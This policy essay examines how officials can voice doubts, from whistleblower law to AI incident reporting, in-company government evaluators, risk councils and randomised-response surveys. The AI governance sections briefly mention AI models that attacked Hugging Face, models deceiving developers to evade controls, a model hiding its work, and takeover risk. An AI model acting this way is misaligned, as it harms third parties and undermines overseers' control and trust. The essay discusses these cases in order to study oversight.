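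The law can work when the danger is specific. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, learned that his agency was about to cancel protection on overnight flights to save money, shortly after warning its staff of a possible hijacking plot. He told a reporter, and within days the agency dropped the plan after members of Congress protested. It dismissed him three years later, when it discovered that he was the source. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015, nine years after his dismissal, and such a long wait is discouraging for officials who depend on their salaries.

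The Act protects a policy disagreement only if the official reasonably believes that the decision involves one of the listed wrongs. The Project On Government Oversight imagines an Energy Department employee who objects when the department scraps a programme for detecting nuclear explosions. It isn't clear whether the objection would count as disclosing a danger or as a debatable opinion. The government office that enforces the Act told the group that nobody had tested whether it protects the use of a dissent channel.

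Lawrence Criscione, an NRC engineer, believed his agency was ignoring the danger to a reactor downstream of a large dam. In 2012 he sent an unclassified report to several congressional offices. The agency's inspector general, whose job includes protecting whistleblowers, referred him to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. Prosecutors declined to bring a case, and he kept his job.

The Act also leaves out officials whose posts are confidential or involve making policy, so a defence secretary can't use it. Britain's equivalent, passed in 1998, covers workers who report crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety, among other things. Neither law would do much for a minister. She can already speak without a court's help, but she risks losing her place in the cabinet, and no court would restore it.

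### Red teams

All the procedures described so far depend on someone already having doubts. The red teams that the Covid inquiry recommended are meant to raise doubts by challenging official plans. The inquiry wanted each of the United Kingdom's four governments to have red teams, with members from outside government and the civil service, challenge its preparations for major emergencies.

The British government replied in January 2025, supporting more outside challenge in emergency planning and promising a national pandemic exercise, which took place that autumn under the name Pegasus. But an exercise does a different job from a red team. Exercise Cygnus tested whether Britain could carry out its influenza plan, while a good red team would have asked why the plan assumed hundreds of thousands of deaths.

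In an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), small groups discussing a problem came up with more original ideas when a member sincerely disagreed than when a member had been told to play devil's advocate. This fits James Thomson's account of George Ball, the official devil's advocate on Vietnam. Appointing outsiders who sincerely doubt the plan might avoid the problem with assigned dissent, although it gives whoever picks them a good deal of power.

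A red team makes an organisation consider a different view, but that view may be worse than the one it replaces. In 1976 the CIA invited outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge its estimates of Soviet strength. The members were already convinced that the agency was too complacent, and they produced a more alarming picture, much of which turned out to be wrong.

Red teams may also help a decision-maker who already has private doubts. A minister who suspects that the influenza plan is too narrow can ask for a red team, let it make the argument in front of her colleagues, and then agree with it. This is much less risky for her than dissenting herself, and it might be the easiest way for a cabinet member to escape preference falsification.

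### A duty of candour

In September 2025 the British government introduced the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, better known as the Hillsborough law. The name refers to a 1989 crush at a football stadium that killed 97 people and that the police blamed on the fans. Andy Burnham, now prime minister, proposed an earlier version of the bill in 2017 as a backbench MP.

The bill would require public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries, inquests and similar investigations, and to volunteer relevant information. Those who deliberately or recklessly failed to do so could face up to two years in prison. The bill would also make it an offence to mislead the public in a seriously improper way. In January 2026, the government postponed the remaining House of Commons stages after bereaved families and MPs objected to how the bill treated the intelligence services.

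The duty of candour would mostly apply after a disaster. It might have made the Covid inquiry's evidence more complete, but it wouldn't have made anyone question the influenza plan in 2015. It also wouldn't oblige a minister to announce a private fear about nuclear weapons. The offence of misleading the public could do more before a disaster, because an official who knows that a danger is serious would have a reason not to call it small. But it wouldn't prevent false reassurance from people who believe what they are saying, which is what Letwin and Hancock seem to have received.

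A threat of prison could also backfire. Officials who expect an inquiry to read everything they write may write less down and raise their most serious doubts by phone instead. Fed members responded to publication by preparing more and disagreeing less, though only their reputations were at stake.

### What a minister could use

The defence minister who wants to take missiles off high alert has fewer options than her staff.

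| Channel | Can the decision-maker use it to voice a doubt? | Kinds of case it can help |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent Channel | No, the secretary of state only receives messages | Private dissent by staff |
| Differing professional opinion | Managers can, commissioners can't | Private dissent by staff and managers |
| Ministerial direction | No, the minister can only answer an objection | Private dissent by a department's top civil servant; a minister's lack of attention |
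| Recorded votes and transcripts | Yes | Private dissent; they also help to date a later change of mind |
| Whistleblower law | Rarely | Private dissent about lawbreaking or a specific danger |
| Red team | Indirectly, by letting others make the argument | Lack of attention; it may also bring a later change of mind forward |
| Duty of candour | Only once an investigation begins | None in time, though it improves the evidence on all four |

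Inside action needs no channel, though a transcript would at least let the public judge it within a few years.

British cabinet papers normally stay closed for 20 years, and the minutes often leave out who argued for what. If a minister is losing an argument in cabinet, only a recorded vote would show the public her doubts while she is still in office, and it would also end collective responsibility as Britain practises it. The Bank of England manages with recorded votes, but its committee members don't have to win elections together, and no enemy plans around their disagreements.

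## How could AI governance hear from decision-makers while they are in office?

AI laws have so far done more to help engineers raise concerns than ministers, and they do little for anyone who sets policy. California and the European Union now require AI companies to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. California and the EU also protect people inside the companies who report dangers.

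### What the law provides now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the worst risks. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger, the company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, or use a contract to stop them. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and brief their directors every quarter on the reports they receive.

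SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far lower than harm to a large share of a population.

Developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert the authorities if somebody is in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve death or injury. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face last summer hurt nobody, so the attack would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, lists fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure. According to a column in The Progressive,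 no agency has the power to act on the reports it receives.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the code and the European Commission's guidance don't bind companies or courts, but they are the most authoritative interpretation available until a court rules.

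US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI, and let them seek reinstatement and double back pay. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders that still listed whistleblower protections among the measures deserving Congress's attention. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes another draft bill that includes whistleblower protections and would also override some state laws.

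| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who reports |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Safety staff may; developers must, within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers must, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force for the most capable models | Developers must; the EU's general whistleblower rules cover people who report breaches |
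| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Bill | Employees and contractors could |
| Great American AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Employees could; developers would have to |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Developers would have to, with government evaluators on site |

None of these measures helps an AI minister who privately thinks her government is wrong to let companies test their own models. She isn't a company employee, she has no incident to report, and a lawful policy isn't a breach just because it might end badly.

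A chief executive is in a similar position. The anonymous reports that SB 53 requires go to him and his board, much as the State Department's dissent messages go to the secretary of state. He could make his doubts public, but he might lose investors, staff or his directors' confidence, and the law doesn't protect him from those losses.

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A company whose leaders privately expected disaster and publicly called the danger negligible could face a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the attorney general would need evidence of what the leaders believed. It would be very hard to punish executives for choosing mild words with a reporter, as Jacob Coxon says many do, and it probably should be hard.

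### Government evaluators inside companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their draft SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company released it or even used it internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that looked unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

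Evaluators would make it harder for officials to avoid having doubts, but would not ask them to disclose any. If an evaluator found that a model was hiding its work from its developers, the finding would go to the government, and the secretary would have to block the model or allow it. He could not say later that nobody had asked him, as George Osborne did about lockdowns. The design therefore mainly addresses officials' lack of attention.

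A regulator that could slow both companies could also help a chief executive who would like to slow down but fears that a less careful rival would overtake him. He could give the evaluators his worst test results without discussing them publicly. This kind of inside action might suit people who would never sign an open letter.

The main alternative is an outside auditor. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies in the White House's AI accord have promised to hire one by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work. Each company also picks its own auditor, who will presumably want to be hired again. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complains that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by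 vendors they select. Evaluators on a government salary would avoid this problem.

Evaluators stationed inside AI companies would work among company staff every day and might come to see things as the company does, or hope for a job there. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors at American power reactors after at most seven years. People in AI already change sides often. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives the incident reports. Their experience may make them better at their new jobs, but an evaluator who expects to join a company has a reason to go easy on it.

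Capacity is a more immediate problem. The testing centre has a small budget, and companies can pay far more than the government for the same skills. Some of the tests also don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised the same problem with an earlier set of proposals, whose evaluations and audits relied on methods nobody had developed. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to take effect, although the secretary would have emergency powers almost at once.

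Companies will probably resist, citing cost, delay and trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets is serious, because an evaluator with access to every laboratory would be an attractive target for foreign spies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that copied existing industry practice had become law. The draft would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and only one of its three sponsors is a Republican.

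A secretary could also abuse the power to block a model, for instance by using it against a company whose chief executive had criticised the president. According to the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill includes due process and would allow emergency orders only when there is a serious and immediate danger. It would help to send the evaluators' findings to a congressional committee at the same time as to the secretary, so that Congress could see when the secretary had ignored a warning or acted without one.

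### A standing risk council

Jen Easterly, who led America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposed an AI risks council in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026). Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet the government's top intelligence and security officials every week to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it were true. Their classified assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

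Easterly made the proposal after leaving office, but it is a weak example of retirement syndrome because she had already acted on the issue while running the agency. She had warned about AI in public and set up a body in which technology companies, including AI laboratories, shared information about threats with the government. She says the body lacked regular meetings and consequences.

The White House already has something similar. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks, including "model control and accountability". It is also setting up a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems. *Super Intelligence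 Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who thought it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about AI, is responsible for building that system. If he decides which reports deserve attention, his view of the danger will affect what everyone else hears, though a sceptic may still run the system well. Easterly's council would involve more people.

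A weekly council would have been useful to Oliver Letwin, whose officials told him that others were dealing with pandemics, because he could have asked the people doing the work in person. The council would also let a worried official raise the subject every week without seeming obsessive.

If the council looks for the most dangerous explanation every week, it will raise false alarms. Suppose it meets 520 times in ten years, and a disaster is developing on two of those occasions. If it detects both but also raises the alarm in 10 percent of the other weeks, it will raise about 54 alarms, of which two are real. Because about 96 percent of the alarms would be false, officials would gradually learn to ignore them.

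False alarms matter less if the first response is mild. Asking for another week of tests does little harm even if 52 of 54 requests turn out to be unnecessary, whereas needlessly shutting down a company's research 52 times would end the council. Easterly's range of responses allows for this if the White House official starts with the mildest one.

Secrecy is harder to fix, because a worried member could tell the council everything, see nothing happen, and still feel that she had done her duty. Lyndon Johnson's White House treated its doubters on Vietnam in roughly this way. To help with this, the council could tell Congress each quarter how many of its recommendations the White House had accepted, without saying what they were. The council might also develop groupthink, since company leaders and security officials share an interest in staying ahead of China. Including university critics with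 the necessary clearances would help.

### Signed risk statements

Current proposals for AI governance include evaluators and councils. No major AI bill is known to include the designs below, and the case for them is inferred from experience with nuclear weapons and central banks, and from survey research.

The closest model for a signed risk statement is the annual assessment of the American nuclear arsenal. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories and the officer who heads Strategic Command must each give a personal assessment of whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to test one. The secretaries of defence and energy may add comments but must pass the assessments unchanged to the president, who sends them to Congress. The directors must also use red teams to challenge their conclusions.

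A similar law for AI could require a yearly statement from the responsible minister, the chief executive of each leading company, and the heads of the government's testing institute and intelligence services. The AI Security Institute's letter to Andy Burnham in November came close to this, but no law required the institute to write it or Burnham to publish it.

The usefulness of a signed statement would depend heavily on the questions officials were asked. The nuclear assessments cover whether the weapons would work, so a commander who shared Lee Butler's doubts about the war plan would have no obvious place to express them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* suggests questions for people who propose AI policies, and two would suit a signed statement: what evidence would change your mind about a risk, and do you expect it to arrive before it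 is too late to act? Officials could also list what they had asked for and not received, and give a rough probability for some defined event. The number would be a guess, but if an official wrote 2 percent one year and 8 percent the next, a legislator could ask why it had risen.

Officials have to think about such a statement before signing it, so it addresses lack of attention. It also records when they change their minds. It gives those who privately disagree a chance to say so, though a British minister's statement would still have to be consistent with government policy. It might therefore work better for agency heads to write the assessment and ministers to publish a reply.

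Ministers would resist having to publish their views on catastrophic risk because the opposition would quote every worrying sentence back at them. Requiring statements on a fixed date each year would help a little, since nobody could treat publication itself as a scandal. Lawyers would fill the statements with every conceivable danger. American chief executives already certify their companies' accounts and can go to prison for knowingly signing false ones, but accounts can be audited, unlike beliefs. A sensible law would therefore punish signatories for concealing facts, such as a failed safety test, but not for honest forecasts that proved wrong.

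Advisers might also become less frank if they expected their advice to be made public. The law can avoid most of this problem by making the official's conclusion public and keeping the advice behind it confidential.

Another objection is that admitting fear would encourage rival countries. This is partly true, because a statement describing a weakness in the country's defences would help an attacker, and such details belong in a classified annex. But an official who says that nobody yet knows how to control much more powerful AI reveals very little, because Chinese developers have the same problem. Saying so might even make an agreement easier to reach.

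### Minutes published after a delay

The Super Intelligence Force and Burnham's new cabinet committee on AI could both publish minutes after a fixed delay, as central banks do. Company boards could do the same, since the six companies in the White House accord aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

The Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its meetings after about five years, which would be much too long a delay for AI governance. Paul Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and transcripts published after a takeover would come too late to help prevent it. But a shorter delay makes people more careful about what they say, and Fed members deferred more to their chairman even when publication was five years away.

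One compromise would be to publish decisions after three months, with a paragraph from anyone who disagreed, and to keep the full discussion closed for two years. A reviewer from outside the committee would remove security secrets, because ministers tend to treat embarrassing passages as sensitive. This would help private dissenters who are willing to have their disagreement known fairly soon. It would also show how long a committee had spent discussing loss of control.

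Prime ministers would object, rightly, that publishing minutes after a delay weakens collective responsibility. They could also get round the rule by settling things before the meeting. In 2023 the Cabinet Office went to court to avoid giving the Covid inquiry Boris Johnson's unedited WhatsApp messages, and lost. The judgment helped the inquiry, but it also gave ministers a reason to be careful about what they write down. Delayed minutes work best where a committee has to vote, as the Fed's does, because the members can't hold the vote by phone beforehand.

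### Exit interviews

Departing officials could all answer the same questions in a recorded interview during their last week in office. The Institute for Government has interviewed former British ministers since 2015 and publishes the transcripts, but the ministers volunteer and know that the public will read what they say. A government-run exit interview could go immediately to the official's successor and the chair of a legislative committee, and become public two years later.

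This takes few resources, and it reaches people when they have least to lose from the government they are leaving. The most valuable question might be what they never got round to examining. A successor could act on the answer, whereas Letwin's regrets about pandemics became public seven years after he left, when Covid-19 had already struck.

But an exit interview would have got little from some of the best-known converts. Butler and William Perry both say they left their posts believing that the nuclear danger was receding, and they would presumably have told the interviewer so. Exit interviews can reveal private dissent or a lack of attention, but not a change of mind that happens later.

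Officials could give sealed interviews while in office. If Kanishka Narayan had done so when he became AI minister, and again each year, historians could later see whether he grew more worried about extinction in the autumn of 2026 or only became free to say so. Sealed interviews would also discourage retired officials from inventing early doubts. But nobody would learn of an official's concerns while the interview stayed sealed, and a leak could end a career.

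For AI companies, the interviewer could be a regulator. In a confidential interview, Coxon might have given names and dates for the private fears he described, and the regulator could have checked them. SB 53 would already bar companies from using contracts to block many such disclosures to the authorities by their safety staff. Companies would reasonably worry about disgruntled employees, so an interviewer would need to look for a second source before acting. Former ministers have a different reason to be bland. If AI companies are among their likely employers, as they were for Rishi Sunak and George Osborne, they may prefer not to be on record as frightened of those companies.

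### Letters that wait for enough signatures

When worried officials stay silent because each is waiting for others to speak, a conditional letter could let them speak together. Each official gives her name in confidence to someone they all trust, perhaps a retired judge, and says how many signatures the letter needs before hers may appear. The judge publishes the letter with the names of the largest group whose conditions are all met, and keeps the other names secret.

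Suppose 30 officials come forward. Five will sign if the letter has at least 10 names, ten more will sign if it has at least 15, and the other fifteen will sign only if it has at least 40. A letter with 10 names is impossible because only five people would accept it, and a letter with 40 is impossible because only 30 people have come forward. A letter with 15 works because the first two groups add up to 15, so the judge publishes those names. Without the judge, nobody would have signed, because even the boldest five wanted at least 10 names on the letter.

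Lawyers call this an information escrow. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the idea in a 2012 law review article. Callisto, an American non-profit, uses a version of it for sexual assault and acts on a victim's report once another victim has named the same person.

The design helps only with private dissent. It works for agency staff, scientists and perhaps junior ministers, but a prime minister has no equals to sign with. Governments would see a joint letter as organised disloyalty. In countries with a politically neutral civil service, that objection would be partly justified, because a letter from 200 officials a month before an election could change the result. A rule against publishing during election campaigns would prevent the worst cases. Signatories could also send the letter to a legislative committee first, which would be easier to defend than sending it to a newspaper.

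The judge's list is the weak point because a leak or a court order would first expose the fifteen most cautious people in the example, who never agreed to be known. Software can split the list among several holders so that none of them can read it alone, but officials would have to trust the software. A letter can also mislead by leaving out everyone who disagreed. Fifteen signatures from 20 people invited would suggest wider agreement than fifteen from 900, so the letter should state how many people the organisers invited.

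### An anonymous survey of 100 officials

A survey can show how many officials share a concern without any of them signing a statement. A promise of anonymity may not be enough for people who work with intelligence agencies. But if each answer depends partly on a private coin flip, someone who reads it can't be sure that the official shares the concern.

A survey could ask 100 officials whether current policy leaves an unacceptable risk of losing control over AI. Each official would privately toss a coin, then answer truthfully if it landed heads and say "yes" regardless of her view if it landed tails. Anyone who saw a "yes" couldn't tell whether it was the official's view or the result of the coin toss.

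Suppose 65 say "yes". About 50 of the coins should have landed tails, which accounts for 50 of the answers. The other 15 came from the 50 or so officials who answered truthfully, and 15 out of 50 is 30 percent. As a formula, if *p* is the share who hold the concern, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.5 + 0.5*p*. Rearranging gives

*p* = (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.30

The estimate is rough because the coins won't split exactly 50–50. If the 100 officials are a random sample of a much larger group, the standard error of the "yes" share is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100), or about 4.8 percentage points. Dividing by 0.5 doubles it to 9.5 points. The 95 percent range extends about twice that far on either side of the estimate, so the true figure probably lies between 11 and 49 percent. If the 100 are everyone in the group, only the coins add error, and the range narrows to between 14 and 46 percent.

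A direct question to a sample of 100, answered honestly, would have a standard error of 4.6 points. A coin-flip survey would need about 433 officials to match that, so it is worth using only if people would lie when asked directly. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro (2016) tested this by comparing Mississippi voters' survey answers about an abortion referendum with the official result. Direct questions gave a badly skewed figure, and a survey with a randomising device came much closer.

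The method can still give a wrong estimate if people don't follow the rules of the coin toss. An official who gets tails but isn't worried may not want to say that she is. If ten such officials say "no" instead, the number of "yes" answers falls from 65 to 55 and the estimate drops from 30 percent to 10 percent.

The protection is also incomplete. If a minister initially thinks each official has a 30 percent chance of being worried, a "yes" from one of them should raise his estimate for that official to 46 percent (0.30 / 0.65). He can become more certain if he can track the same person's answers through repeated surveys. A worried official says "yes" every time, while an unworried one has a 1 in 32 chance of saying it five times in a row. After five "yes" answers, the minister can be about 93 percent sure that the official is worried. Officials should therefore reuse the result of their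 first coin toss for as long as the question stays the same.

The survey would reveal private dissent and tell each worried official roughly how many colleagues share her concern, which might persuade some to speak. It wouldn't address inattention, since officials who have never considered the risk will answer "no". Heads of department would resist the survey, and the opposition party would turn "30 percent of officials" into a slogan. Publishing the range and the exact question wouldn't prevent that, but it would help others respond. A legislature's audit office would be a better organiser than a campaign group or the department itself.

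Members of small groups are the hardest to protect, which is a problem because the most powerful people work in them. In a cabinet committee of five, each "yes" moves the estimate by 40 percentage points, so the result is nearly worthless. The organisers could make it more accurate by replacing the coin with a die, so that members answer truthfully on one to five and automatically say "yes" on a six. But by the same calculation as before, a "yes" would then mean a 72 percent chance that the member was worried, and the prime minister could identify which members probably were.
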